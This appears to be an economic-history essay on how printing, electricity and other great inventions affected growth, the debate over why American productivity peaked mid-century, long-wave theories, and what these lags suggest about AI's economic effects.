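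Another difficulty is that the advantage of printing was concentrated in ports. In a smaller set of cities with a continuous record, it was 1.39 in logarithms among ports, a fourfold difference in growth, but only 0.10 elsewhere, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Dittmar argues that printed commercial knowledge was most useful where merchants had cheap transport by water. That is possible, but sea trade also changed greatly in the sixteenth century, and because only 16 of the ports had early presses, a handful of unusual ones could produce much of the result. Leaving out English cities makes little difference, so London is not responsible.

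The comparison of cities is persuasive evidence that places with early presses did better, but we should not put much weight on the largest estimates.

The estimates also don't conflict with Clark's. Suppose a tenth of Europeans lived in cities, printing made the cities 5% larger by 1600, and people who moved to them doubled their output. National income would then be less than 0.5% higher after a century. If printing made the cities 20% larger, as the 68% figure implies, the gain would be just under 2%. Both gains would be smaller if some of the migrants came from other cities, though Dittmar assumes this was not a major effect. Because he had only one population figure per century, his results can't show whether cities began to grow suddenly or gradually.

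### Manuals, rival printers and the Reformation

Dittmar thinks the main economic benefit of printing came from books that taught business skills. The first known printed book of mathematics, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young people who hoped to become merchants. In 1494 Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two accounts so that errors are easier to find. Printers issued hundreds of different manuals for merchants between 1480 and 1550, some with tables for calculating interest and tariffs.

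But merchants in a city without a press could buy these manuals from elsewhere. Contracts between printers in Lyon and Poitiers, about 360 kilometres apart, allowed for transport adding 20% to the price of a book. This was small compared with the fall in book prices since 1450. Dittmar replies that dealers carried only a few copies of a few titles, and that pamphlets and price lists seldom travelled. Printers' workshops also brought scholars, merchants and craftsmen together.

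Religion and literature dominated early printing, and books on technology and business became common only in the eighteenth century. Industrial techniques still spread mainly when skilled workers moved, as printing itself had. This helps explain why cheap books did not soon lead to faster industrial growth.

The fall in book prices after 1450 probably depended on how fast new printing firms opened as well as on Gutenberg's technique. Dittmar and Skipper Seabold found in *New media and competition* that prices fell when another firm entered a city's market. Guilds and governments did little to keep new printers out, but a set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, and 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500.

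Printing had a faster effect on religion. Martin Luther began publicly criticizing the Catholic Church in 1517, and pamphlets in German made him the first best-selling author. Davide Cantoni, Dittmar and Noam Yuchtman found that the Reformation quickly moved resources in Germany from religious to secular uses. Protestant rulers seized monasteries, graduates of Protestant universities increasingly took secular jobs, and builders put up fewer churches and more administrative buildings. Printing contributed to this abrupt economic change, but the change was in who controlled resources and how they used them, and it need not have raised total output.

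Religious conflict makes the long-term effect of printing on growth harder to measure. It contributed to the Thirty Years War of 1618–48, when the output of German presses fell by about 80% and some German regions lost up to 30% of their people. Between 1500 and 1800, Germany's early printing cities grew more slowly than its other cities. Dittmar suggests that the war cancelled out whatever the early printing cities had gained from printing. If printing helped to cause the conflict, part of that loss should be counted among printing's economic effects.

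## Why did American productivity grow fastest in the middle of the twentieth century?

American total factor productivity grew much faster between about 1920 and the early 1970s than before or since. Some economists see the surge as the late result of a cluster of nineteenth-century inventions, including electric power and the petrol engine, which were already several decades old when it began. Others credit more recent causes, such as the roads and research laboratories of the 1930s.

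Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, made new estimates for 1899–1941 and joined them to official figures for the years after the Second World War:

| Period | TFP growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 0.93 |
| 1909–19 | 0.64 |
| 1919–29 | 1.63 |
| 1929–41 | 1.86 |
| 1948–60 | 1.98 |
| 1960–73 | 2.21 |
| 1973–89 | 0.48 |
| 1989–2000 | 0.97 |
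| 2000–07 | 1.44 |

On these averages, productivity growth rose in every period from 1919 to 1973, then fell by more than three quarters, so the surge ended more abruptly than it began. Growth partly recovered in the 1990s but was back to roughly half a per cent a year in 2007–19, according to official figures.

The date of the peak depends on the data. Gordon (2000), in *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth*, found that TFP growth was slow in the late nineteenth century, peaked in 1928–50 and became slow again after 1972. Moses Abramovitz and Paul David also placed the peak in the second quarter of the century. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, narrowed it to the years between the crash of 1929 and America's entry into the war. Their fastest periods compare as follows (only the last row includes farming):

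| Estimate | Fastest period | TFP growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon, standard data | 1928–50 | 1.90 |
| Gordon, after his adjustments | 1950–64 | 1.13 |
| Abramovitz and David | 1929–48 | 1.54 |
| Field | 1929–41 | 2.31 |
| Bakker and colleagues | 1960–73 | 2.21 |

Gordon's peak moved mainly because he changed the figures for capital. He assumed that firms kept old buildings and machines longer during the Depression and the war, when they bought few new ones. If so, they had more capital in 1950 than the standard figures show, which lowers TFP growth before 1950 relative to growth afterwards. Field objected that worn-out equipment does less work, and that new machines often contain improvements the statistics leave out. Nobody has good evidence of how long firms kept their equipment.

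### Gordon's cluster of inventions

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, attributes the fast mid-century growth to the timing of inventions. His main clusters are electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and drugs, and entertainment and communications. Elsewhere he adds running water and urban sanitation. Most of these began between the 1870s and the 1890s, and each led to further inventions over the following decades. For example, electric motors made refrigerators and air conditioning possible, and the combustion engine led to lorries, motorways and supermarkets. In Gordon's account, these later inventions raised productivity most between about 1920 and 1970, and growth then slowed because the main uses of the original inventions were already in place.

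Gordon also attributed the growth partly to restrictions on immigration and imports, which raised American wages in the middle of the century and gave firms a reason to economise on labour. This pressure weakened when the country reopened to both.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon gave more attention to the 1930s and the war. He argued that New Deal laws strengthened unions, raising wages and shortening hours, and that employers responded by getting more out of each hour of work. During the war, manufacturers learned to produce more with the same workers and machines, and after 1945 they kept using what they had learned. The government also paid for many new factories and machine tools that private firms later took over. Bakker and colleagues report his revised estimates of TFP growth as 0.46% a year in 1890–1920, 1.89% in 1920–70 and 0.64% in 1970–2014.

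Gordon thinks nothing comparable can happen again, because many of these changes were possible only once. Americans went from travelling at the speed of a horse to that of a jet by 1958, and airliners have got no faster since. Households, likewise, could stop carrying water by hand only once. He ranks computers well below the earlier inventions. One of his reasons, given in NBER's *The New Economy in Historic Perspective*, is that he could think and type no faster in 2000 than on his 1983 personal computer, which had a hundredth of the memory.

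This last claim is a forecast, and the slow growth since 1970 is weak evidence for it. If electricity took forty years to raise productivity, a few slow decades after the first computers do not show that computers matter less. Gordon's examples show that particular improvements have limits, but a new technology could raise productivity in a different way.

### Field's case for the 1930s

Most economists overlooked the productivity growth of the 1930s partly because of the dates used to measure it. John Kendrick, whose 1961 figures underlie much of the later work, compared 1929, when unemployment was 3.2%, with 1937, when it was 14.3%. Output per unit of input tends to fall in a slump because firms keep workers and machines they cannot fully use, so the comparison understates how much techniques had improved. Field used Kendrick's data but ended the period in 1941, when unemployment was down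 to 9.9%. With that end date, TFP outside farming grew by 2.02% a year in 1919–29, 2.31% in 1929–41 and 1.29% in 1941–48.

On these figures, about three quarters of the rise in TFP between 1929 and 1948 came before the United States entered the war. War production can hardly explain that part of the rise, because only 2.5% of American military spending in 1941–45 had occurred by the end of 1941.

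Field also doubts that wartime experience raised later productivity much. Output per hour in making airframes rose by 160% between early 1942 and late 1944, but in the munitions industries as a whole it rose by only about 25% between 1939 and 1944. Manufacturers also stopped making many of these products when the war ended. Field (2026) restates this view in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, where he calls the war a detour. He says manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945 as firms switched to unfamiliar goods and ran short of materials such as rubber.

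He gives three main causes for the gains of the 1930s. Factories finished converting to electric motors and the new layouts that went with them. Companies expanded their research laboratories even while dismissing other workers, and their research staff grew from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940. DuPont's laboratory, for example, developed nylon. Finally, governments built roads, bridges, dams and airports. The value of streets and highways rose from 6.5% of the private capital stock in 1929 to 10.7% in 1941.

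Roads helped lorry operators, wholesalers and shops to deliver more with the same staff and vehicles. This fits the shift in productivity growth away from manufacturing. Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, calculated that manufacturing accounted for 83% of TFP growth outside farming in 1919–29 but only 48% in 1929–41. Transport, public utilities and distribution supplied much of the rest. Railways had little money to invest, so they reorganised instead, and their TFP growth rose from 1.6% to 2.9% a year while their capital shrank.

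Field's explanation is compatible with much of Gordon's, since lorries need engines and the new factories needed motors. But in Field's explanation, the timing of the growth depends on what governments and companies did in the 1930s as well as on what inventors had done half a century earlier.

### Rebuilding the accounts

Bakker and colleagues thought that Kendrick had credited technology with gains that came from education. Kendrick adjusted for workers moving into better-paid occupations and industries, but not for better schooling within an occupation. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 who attended high school rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% in 1938.

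They therefore grouped the workers in each industry by age, sex and education, and gave more weight to groups that earned higher wages in 1940. Suppose graduates earn 50% more than other workers. A firm that replaces its ten non-graduate workers with ten graduates then has 50% more labour input. If its output also rises by 50%, its TFP has not changed.

By this measure, the quality of labour improved by 0.8% a year in 1899–1941, not Kendrick's 0.3%, which lowers the estimate of TFP growth from 1.7% to 1.3% a year. Robert Solow famously attributed seven eighths of the growth in output per hour in 1909–49 to technical change, but Bakker and colleagues attribute only 60% of the growth in 1899–1941 to TFP.

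For 1929–41 they also improved the figures for capital. A machine that wears out in ten years has to earn more each year than a building of the same price that lasts fifty, so they gave machines a larger weight. Kendrick's data, including farming, imply TFP growth of 2.27% a year. The new treatment of labour lowers this by 0.30 percentage points and that of capital by 0.11, leaving 1.86%. This is below the rates for 1948–60 and 1960–73, which official statisticians had calculated in a similar way.

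Field had meanwhile raised his own estimate. He found that TFP rose by about 0.92% when unemployment fell by one percentage point. Unemployment was 6.1 points higher in 1941 than in 1948, so he calculated what full employment would have added to annual growth over the twelve years from 1929:

$$\frac{0.92 \times 6.1}{12} \approx 0.47 \text{ percentage points}$$

Bakker and colleagues replied that his unemployment figure for 1941 counted people on government relief work as unemployed. Excluding those workers lowers the rate to about 6% and the correction to 0.17 points. They would prefer no correction, because wages rose by more than 10% in 1941, which suggests employers were already short of workers.

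Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer conclude that only a correction as large as Field's could put the 1930s first. But two of the adjustments they list would together have the same effect. Field's use of newer output data adds 0.23 percentage points, and their own smaller correction adds 0.17. This raises growth in 1929–41 to 2.26%, just above the 2.21% for 1960–73. They have reasons for rejecting both adjustments, which also refer to the economy without farming, but a ranking this close should not carry much weight. In the published version, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (2019), they say only that the 1930s are unlikely to have had the century's fastest growth. Even their lower figure is high for a period that includes the Great Depression.

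### How widely the growth was spread

Kendrick's detailed figures covered about half of the private economy. Bakker and colleagues covered 78% of it, in 38 industries, and weighted each industry's TFP growth by its share of output. A large industry could therefore contribute more than a small one whose TFP grew faster. TFP in cinemas and other spectator entertainment grew by 5.5% a year in 1899–1941, but the industry was so small that it added only 0.03 percentage points to national growth. TFP in wholesale and retail trade grew by only 1.6% a year, but trade made up 14% of the economy, so it added 0.22 points. The next largest contributors were railways and farming.

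They then added up the contributions of the industries in Gordon's clusters, which came to 38% of TFP growth over the period. The share rose from 29% in 1899–1909 to 45% in 1929–41. These figures include wholesale and retail trade, because Gordon regards supermarkets as a product of the combustion engine. Without trade, the share for the whole period falls to 21%.

The clusters were therefore important, but most of the growth occurred in other industries. By comparison, computing and related industries supplied about 54% of American TFP growth outside farming from 1974 to 2012, when growth was much slower.

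But an industry can owe its growth to an invention made elsewhere. Tractors, pesticides and artificial fertiliser helped farm productivity grow quickly in the 1930s, yet this calculation leaves farming outside the clusters. It includes shops, although better management could have raised their productivity without cars. The 38% is only a rough guide to which inventions were responsible, because it measures where productivity rose.

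To allow for such spillovers, Bakker and colleagues tested whether TFP growth sped up more in industries that acquired more of the new equipment. They found a link within manufacturing, and including it raises the clusters' share to 50% in the 1920s and 56% in the 1930s. These shares are uncertain because the link for the 1930s disappears when the rest of the economy is included, and each manufacturing estimate relies on only 19 industries.

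### What electricity added

Electricity is the part of the cluster that economists have measured most closely. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimated its contribution with the kind of growth accounting he used for steam. His results, in percentage points of annual growth, were:

| Source | 1899–1929 | 1919–29 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital in power companies | 0.21 | 0.18 |
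| More electrical equipment in factories | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| TFP growth in power companies and electrical engineering | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Spillovers in factories | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.98 |

Over the thirty years, electricity added more than steam did at its peak in Britain (0.41 points) and a little less than computing did in 1974–90 (about 0.7). Its contribution in the 1920s was larger than computing's before the late 1990s, but most of it comes from an estimate of spillovers that Crafts took from David and Wright. They attributed 2.4 points of manufacturing's annual TFP growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this added roughly 0.7 points for the economy as a whole.

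Crafts returned to the question with Bakker and Woltjer, using better data and more industries. They found a spillover of only 0.60 points in manufacturing, or about 0.16 points for the whole economy. Replacing the table's 0.7 with 0.16 reduces electricity's total in the 1920s from 0.98 to about 0.44, close to steam's peak. Electricity was important in the 1920s on both estimates, but on the newer one it accounted for only about 14% of the decade's TFP growth.

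### War research and breakthrough patents

Even if wartime production taught manufacturers little, wartime science may have had lasting effects. From 1941 the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and many other projects. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, in *America, Jump-Started* (2023), found that places that did more of this research became centres of invention in the same fields, and that the effect lasted until at least the 1970s. This is good evidence that the war influenced what Americans invented and where, but the national gain can't be calculated from local gains, as with the county comparisons for railways.

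In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy looked for breakthroughs over a much longer period by using computers to compare the wording of American patents since 1840. A patent scored highly if it was unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones, which suggests that it was new and that others built on it. They found three surges in the number of high-scoring patents. Electricity and transport led the first, in the 1880s; chemicals and electricity led the second, in the 1920s and 1930s; and computing and communications led the third, after 1980.

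The first surge fits Gordon's dates well. The second makes his lag harder to identify, because the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s could have come from the inventions of the 1880s, seventy years later, or from those of the 1930s, twenty or thirty years later. Gordon can count the later inventions as part of the same clusters, and many of them surely were. But if a cluster includes important inventions made fifty years after it began, the long delay is partly a result of how he defines the cluster.

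### Does the timing prove the explanation?

The inventions alone were not enough to produce America's rapid growth. British and German firms also had access to electricity, engines and modern chemistry, and German inventors had developed some of the most important techniques. Yet German manufacturing's output per hour fell from 60% of the American level in 1909 to 45% in 1936, and British manufacturing fell behind too. Bakker and colleagues attribute America's faster growth to its better-educated workforce, larger spending on research and stronger competition, which forced inefficient firms to improve or close. In 1930, American industry spent about ten times as much on research as British industry, though the American economy was only about four times as large.

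The European figures are consistent with Gordon's argument, since other countries could have used the same inventions later, and most rich countries did close much of the gap with the United States after 1945. But they also mean that the date of an invention does not determine when it takes effect. If the lag can be anywhere from thirty to ninety years, almost any period of fast growth will follow some cluster of great inventions.

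The evidence for a delayed effect is strongest for electricity in factories, because productivity growth tended to speed up more in industries that acquired more motors in the 1920s. Nobody has similarly traced growth over the whole of 1920–70 to the inventions of the 1870s to 1890s. The timing fits Gordon's view that this cluster of inventions raised productivity after a lag, but it also fits explanations that give more weight to schooling, roads and research.

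## Do great inventions come in waves?

Gordon needs only one cluster of great inventions to explain American growth in the middle of the twentieth century. Other economists believe that such clusters recur about every 40 to 60 years, and that each sets off a new cycle of faster and slower growth, which they call a long wave. The theory makes two claims, that breakthroughs cluster and that output growth rises and falls at regular intervals, and either could be true without the other.

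### From prices to innovations

The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev made the idea famous in the 1920s, though he was not the first to suggest it. Korotayev and Grinin, in *Kondratieff Waves and Global Studies*, list several forerunners, and William Beveridge had already found a 54-year cycle in wheat prices. Kondratiev took many series of prices and output, removed the long-term trend from each and looked for cycles in what remained.

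The results depend on the trend he removed. If a series follows a curve, a straight trend line will lie above it in some periods and below it in others, and the difference will look like a wave. *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003) notes that critics had raised this problem by 1942, and that a flexible enough choice of trend can produce almost any long cycle. The evidence was also much better for prices than for output. As late as 2005, *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses) described the long wave as mostly a cycle in prices.

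The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed a cause for the waves in *Business Cycles* (1939). In his account, few people are bold enough to introduce something radically new. Once one of them succeeds, imitators follow in growing numbers, banks lend to them, and prices and interest rates rise. Eventually the new products and methods disturb costs and prices so much that nobody can plan reliably. Innovation then slows, and the economy settles at a higher level.

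Schumpeter never gave a full list of dates, so the American economist Simon Kuznets compiled one for his review of the book, and Schumpeter checked it:

| Main innovations | Prosperity | Recession | Depression | Revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, iron, steam | 1787–1800 | 1801–13 | 1814–27 | 1828–42 |
| Railways | 1843–57 | 1858–69 | 1870–85 | 1886–97 |
| Electricity, cars | 1898–1911 | 1912–25 | 1926–39 | – |

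### Kuznets's objections

Kuznets (1940), in *Schumpeter's Business Cycles*, asked why innovations should bunch. If bold entrepreneurs are rare but always present, and there are plenty of things to try, an entrepreneur can start a new industry while imitators are still crowding into the last. Innovation would then be steady. He considered the reply that a major innovation disrupts the economy so much that no other can succeed until things settle down, but thought this made the theory true by definition. Another possible reply was that inventions themselves come in bunches, but that would also need explaining.

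He also objected that Schumpeter had not shown that the waves existed in output as well as prices. Later figures make the problem clearer. Steam belongs to the first wave in the table, but Crafts found that it added almost nothing to British growth before 1830. Bakker and colleagues estimate that US TFP grew twice as fast in 1929–41, mostly during the depression, as in 1899–1909, during the prosperity phase of the third wave. Schumpeter could partly explain this, because in his basic model output rises little during the boom and more in the recession that follows. But then fast growth could fall in almost any phase of the wave.

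### Three explanations for the bunching

The German economist Gerhard Mensch tried to answer Kuznets's first objection in 1975. He argued that firms neglect radical ideas while their existing products are profitable, and risk them only when a depression leaves them little choice. In his view, although inventions may arrive at any time, basic innovations, the first commercial uses of radically new techniques, cluster in depressions such as those of the 1880s and 1930s. Field found that American companies did expand their research during the 1930s. But Khan and Sokoloff found that America's great inventors had been more active when business was good, the opposite of what Mensch's theory suggests.

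John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete replied in 1981 that the date of first use hardly matters, because a technology affects the economy only as it spreads. What needs to bunch, in their view, is diffusion. Economists often describe diffusion with an S-shaped logistic curve, in which the share of users who have adopted a technology, s, grows at the rate:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = b\,s(1-s)$$

Here b sets the overall speed of adoption. Adoption is fastest when half the eventual users have the technology, about five times as fast as when 5% have it. Two technologies that appeared forty years apart can therefore have their greatest effect at the same time. For example, if one appeared in 1840 and took sixty years to reach half its eventual users, and another appeared in 1880 and took twenty, both spread fastest in 1900.

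The same arithmetic can work against the theory, because two technologies introduced in the same year can peak forty years apart. Silverberg reports that Kuznets expected differences in diffusion to blur any wave. One answer is that a few technologies, such as railways, are so large that they dominate total investment. Nebojsa Nakicenovic found that major transport and energy systems often took about fifty years to spread and followed one another at intervals of about fifty years. Other technologies spread faster and at less regular intervals, and nobody has explained why infrastructure should follow this pattern.

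The economist Carlota Perez added finance and institutions to the theory. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes an installation period of two or three decades in which investors put money into a new group of technologies, usually too much, until a financial crash. Governments and firms then adapt their rules and organisation to the technologies. In the deployment period that follows, the technologies spread through the rest of the economy. Britain's railways fit this pattern fairly well. Investors in the railway mania of the 1840s lost heavily, but the track they had paid for remained.

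Perez dates the start of her five revolutions to 1771 (Arkwright's mill at Cromford), 1829 (the *Rocket* locomotive), 1875 (Andrew Carnegie's steelworks), 1908 (the Ford Model T) and 1971 (Intel's microprocessor). The gaps are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. They average 50 years, but the longest is nearly twice the shortest, and their lengths depend on which event the historian chooses to mark each start. If the third revolution began with Edison's first sales of electric power in 1882, the two middle gaps become 53 and 26 years.

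### Making a list of basic innovations

To avoid relying on a few chosen events, economists compiled long lists of basic innovations and counted how many appeared each year. Mensch drew on a book of case studies by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman. Clark, Freeman and Soete objected that the book was never meant to be a representative sample and focused more on inventions than on their first commercial use. They also questioned how Mensch had chosen and dated his cases.

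In *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, Kleinknecht (1987) pooled three lists of innovations to reduce the effect of personal judgement. The lists were Mensch's, with 133 innovations, Jacob van Duijn's, with 158, and Haustein and Neuwirth's, with 170. An innovation that appeared in all three counted three times, because all the compilers agreed that it was important. The compilers sometimes dated the same innovation differently. For the steamship, one might choose the first commercial success and another the first Atlantic crossing. Kleinknecht kept the differing dates, and says that most were only a few years apart.

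He then compared periods of strong and weak economic growth, shifting them back twelve years because he expected innovation to come before growth. The strong periods for innovation are therefore roughly 1881–1901 and 1927–62. He found little sign of waves before the middle of the nineteenth century, but two clear ones afterwards. Shifting the periods by ten or fifteen years instead gave similar results.

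The economist Solomos Solomou had tested van Duijn's list using different periods, the narrow clusters that Mensch proposed, and found instead that the innovations looked random. Kleinknecht replied that van Duijn's innovations formed broad waves, which such narrow periods would miss. He may be right, but if researchers choose periods to fit the data, a test will find differences between those periods even when the data are random.

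Triple counting can also make a series look heavily bunched when the timing of innovations has not changed. Suppose that innovations arrive independently at an average of two a year. The variance is then also two, because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. If every innovation is counted three times, the mean rises to 6 but the variance rises to 18.

### What random arrival looks like

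Random events also look more bunched than most people expect. Suppose that basic innovations arrive independently at a constant average of five per decade. The Poisson formula gives a 13% chance of eight or more in any decade and a 12% chance of two or fewer. Over two centuries, we should expect two or three decades of each kind. A historian could easily call the busy decades clusters and the sparse ones stalemates, and find a cause for each.

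In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) asked whether innovations cluster in time more than they would if they arrived at random. They combined van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's, counted each innovation once and used the earlier date where the lists differed. The series runs from 1764 to 1976, with between zero and eight innovations a year.

They first had to allow for a rising trend. Suppose that innovations average one a year for a century and three a year for the next. Within each century the variance equals the mean, but over both centuries the mean is 2 and the variance is 3. Growth in the number of innovations can therefore look like bunching. The trend in this series is steep: by de Groot and Franses's estimate, the expected number rose from about 0.3 a year in 1764 to 2.8 in 1976. Silverberg and Verspagen let the expected number for each year, μ, follow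 a curve:

$$\ln \mu_t = a + bt + ct^2$$

They then compared the Poisson model with a negative binomial model, which allows for more variance:

$$\text{variance} = \mu + \alpha\mu^2$$

If α is zero, this is the Poisson case. If μ is 2 and α is 0.5, the variance is 4, twice the Poisson variance. We can think of the expected number of inventions as being multiplied by a new random factor each year, so some years are unusually productive without making the following years more so.

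The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, so innovations were more bunched than they would be if they arrived randomly around a smooth trend. But a long wave also requires productive years to come together and return at regular intervals. Silverberg and Verspagen tested for both patterns and found that a productive year did not make the next one more likely to be productive, and that productive years did not recur at regular intervals. In the working-paper version of *Breaking the Waves*, they concluded that economists who attributed long waves to clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

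The extra variance may be an artifact of how the innovations were dated. If compilers tended to assign innovations of uncertain date to round years such as 1880 or 1900, those years would look unusually productive. The English patents, which have exact dates, showed no bunching of macroinventions between 1700 and 1850.

De Groot and Franses reached a different conclusion about cycles from the same series. They tried every cycle length from 1 to 66 years and kept the five that fitted best, which were 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. Chance could easily produce cycles as strong as the 13- and 34-year ones (p = 0.11 and 0.34). The 61-year cycle looks much stronger (p = 0.0001), even after allowing for the number of lengths they tried.

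However, De Groot and Franses assumed that the variance equalled the mean after allowing for trend and cycles. Silverberg and Verspagen had found that it was higher, which makes p-values like theirs too small. De Groot and Franses also used a constant growth rate for the trend, where Silverberg and Verspagen needed a curve, and a long cycle can partly imitate a curve. The data cover only three and a half cycles of 61 years. The link with the economy also changes over time. Before 1850, the low points of Kondratiev's wave coincided with low points in innovation, but from 1883 they coincided with peaks in innovation.

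### Long cycles in output

Long waves in output could exist without clusters of innovation, so Kuznets's second objection needs a separate test. The usual one is spectral analysis, which splits a series into regular cycles of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each accounts for.

Solomou found no fifty-year cycle in national output. According to de Groot and Franses, his 1998 book reports cycles of about 9 and 25 years for Britain, 5, 11 and 19 years for the United States, and 11 and 24 years for Germany. He concluded that each era had its own mixture of cycles and that countries did not move together.

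Korotayev and Tsirel (2010), in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, found a wave of 52 to 53 years in world output between 1870 and 2007. By their method, random data would produce a wave this strong 4% to 5% of the time. That is modest support, and the period contains only about 2.6 waves. With so few, one unusual episode, such as the world wars and the recovery after them, can create much of the pattern. Even since the 1780s, there has been time for only four or five long waves.

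*When is a Wave a Wave?* (Silverberg, 2005) gives a reason to expect apparent fifty-year waves even if there is no real cycle. In many economic series, slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones, and no particular length stands out. Researchers can identify a cycle only if it fits into their data at least twice, and the longest cycle that does so tends to look the strongest. With 100 to 150 years of statistics, that cycle is 50 to 75 years long. Researchers with five centuries of data on naval power and war have claimed to find cycles of more than a hundred years.

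Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, found that the wave in world growth used to come from rich countries but now comes from developing ones. If so, it is hard to attribute every wave to new technologies in the leading economies, since much of the growth in developing countries comes from adopting existing techniques.

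### Industrial revolutions without a fixed period

If waves came at fixed intervals, economists could at least forecast them. Kleinknecht pointed out in 1987 that extending Schumpeter's dates would put the start of an upswing in the 1990s. American productivity growth sped up in 1995 but slowed again after 2004, whereas each of Schumpeter's upswings lasted more than 25 years.

Freeman and Francisco Louçã gave up the fixed period in *As Time Goes By* (2001). They still divide history since the 1780s into successive waves, each with its own leading technologies, and think the same mechanism produced them all. Angus Maddison, who compiled many of the output statistics, also divided economic history into phases but attributed each to its own causes, such as wars and changes in policy. The two views are hard to test against each other with so few cases.

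Nuvolari proposed in 2019 that historians think of industrial revolutions as "development blocks". The term comes from the Swedish economist Erik Dahmén and refers to groups of technologies and industries that depend on one another to grow, as electric motors depended on power stations and redesigned factories. It implies nothing about when the next block will appear. American patents fit this looser idea better than they fit a cycle. Breakthroughs surged in the 1880s, in the 1920s and 1930s, and after 1980, with different leading technologies each time, but three surges are too few to show that they recur at regular intervals.

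Long swings in growth may arise without clusters of invention. Silverberg describes a model he built with Doris Lehnert, in which innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate and firms have to buy new equipment to use them. Firms invest more in the most profitable techniques and gradually abandon the others. Output in the model shows large swings of 40 to 60 years, without a regular period. In a related model, Reiner Franke found that the length of the swings depended on how long the equipment lasted.

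## What does this history say about whether AI's effects will be abrupt?

Several economic historians expect artificial intelligence (AI) to raise growth only after a long delay, as steam and electricity did. They reason that AI is a general purpose technology like those two, and that what delayed their effects on growth will delay AI's too. If they are right, AI systems could become far more capable within a few years while output growth rises only over decades.

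Crafts's *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021) found that steam, electricity and computing all had large effects on productivity, but the effects of steam and electricity came late. In a University of Sussex summary of the paper, *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he explains that such effects take time because the technology has to improve and get cheaper while firms make other investments, reorganise and learn. He thought AI would probably follow the same course. Garfinkel's *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023) similarly concluded that general purpose technologies usually transform economies very gradually, and some parts of the economy sooner than others.

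The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the argument in 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk on their joint work, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades. He and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products among users. New methods can arrive quickly, but in their view people and organisations adapt slowly, as factory owners did with electricity.

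### Is AI a general purpose technology?

The economists Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis looked for the traits of a general purpose technology (wide use, continuing improvement and innovation by users) in online job advertisements, which appear much sooner than patent citations. Among the emerging technologies they compared, they found that machine learning, together with related data science, was relatively likely to be general purpose. The OECD concluded in 2025 that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, appears to have all three traits. Patents are less helpful, because whether AI looks general purpose in patent data depends on which inventions researchers count as AI.

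Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that economists were too quick to call AI a general purpose technology, and that it is better described as a large technical system. In an electricity network, the classic example, power stations, cables and motors are of little use without one another. AI similarly needs chips, data and software.

AI could meet every criterion for a general purpose technology and still have a fast effect, so the case for gradual change depends on how long earlier technologies took to have their effects, and why.

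### How long were the lags?

Steam's contribution to British growth peaked 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent. Electricity had its large effect in the United States about forty years after Edison first sold power in 1882. American growth accelerated in 1995, 24 years after Intel's microprocessor of 1971. Crafts expected AI to take effect sooner than steam or electricity, because rich countries now spend more on research and have better capital markets. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, also expects a faster effect if computing is any guide, though not the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict.

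Three cases are too few to forecast from, and it is unclear when AI's lag began. In 2012 a neural network, a program that learns from examples, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Counting from then, AI's effect would come in 2036 if its lag matched computing's and in 2052 if it matched electricity's. Counting from the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, the dates become 2046 and 2062. But researchers had built simple neural networks by the late 1950s. Counting from then, the lag has already lasted nearly seventy years, and most of it could be over.

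### Which causes of delay still apply?

AI differs from electricity most importantly in that many users need no new buildings or machines. Under Salter's rule, an owner keeps an old plant that costs 60 to run if a new one would cost 70, including a capital charge of 30. If the new technique runs on computers he already has, and the capital charge falls to 2, its full cost is 42 and he should switch at once. He also has less reason to wait for next year's model, because he can usually subscribe by the month and change later.

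The heavy investment has moved to AI's suppliers, who need data centres full of specialised chips. Data centres are to AI roughly what power stations were to electric motors, and building them can also cause delays. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

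Reorganisation, which delayed the French cotton mills and AT&T, is harder to avoid. A hospital that buys a program for reading scans still has to decide who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes. An AI system that could do a whole job from ordinary instructions would need less reorganisation, since it could replace a worker without changing everyone else's work. Nobody knows how soon such systems will be reliable enough for most jobs.

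Much of the economy is also physical, and software alone can't cut hair or look after small children. Kishtainy cites William Nordhaus's tests for whether computing is about to produce unlimited growth. The economy was far from meeting most of them.

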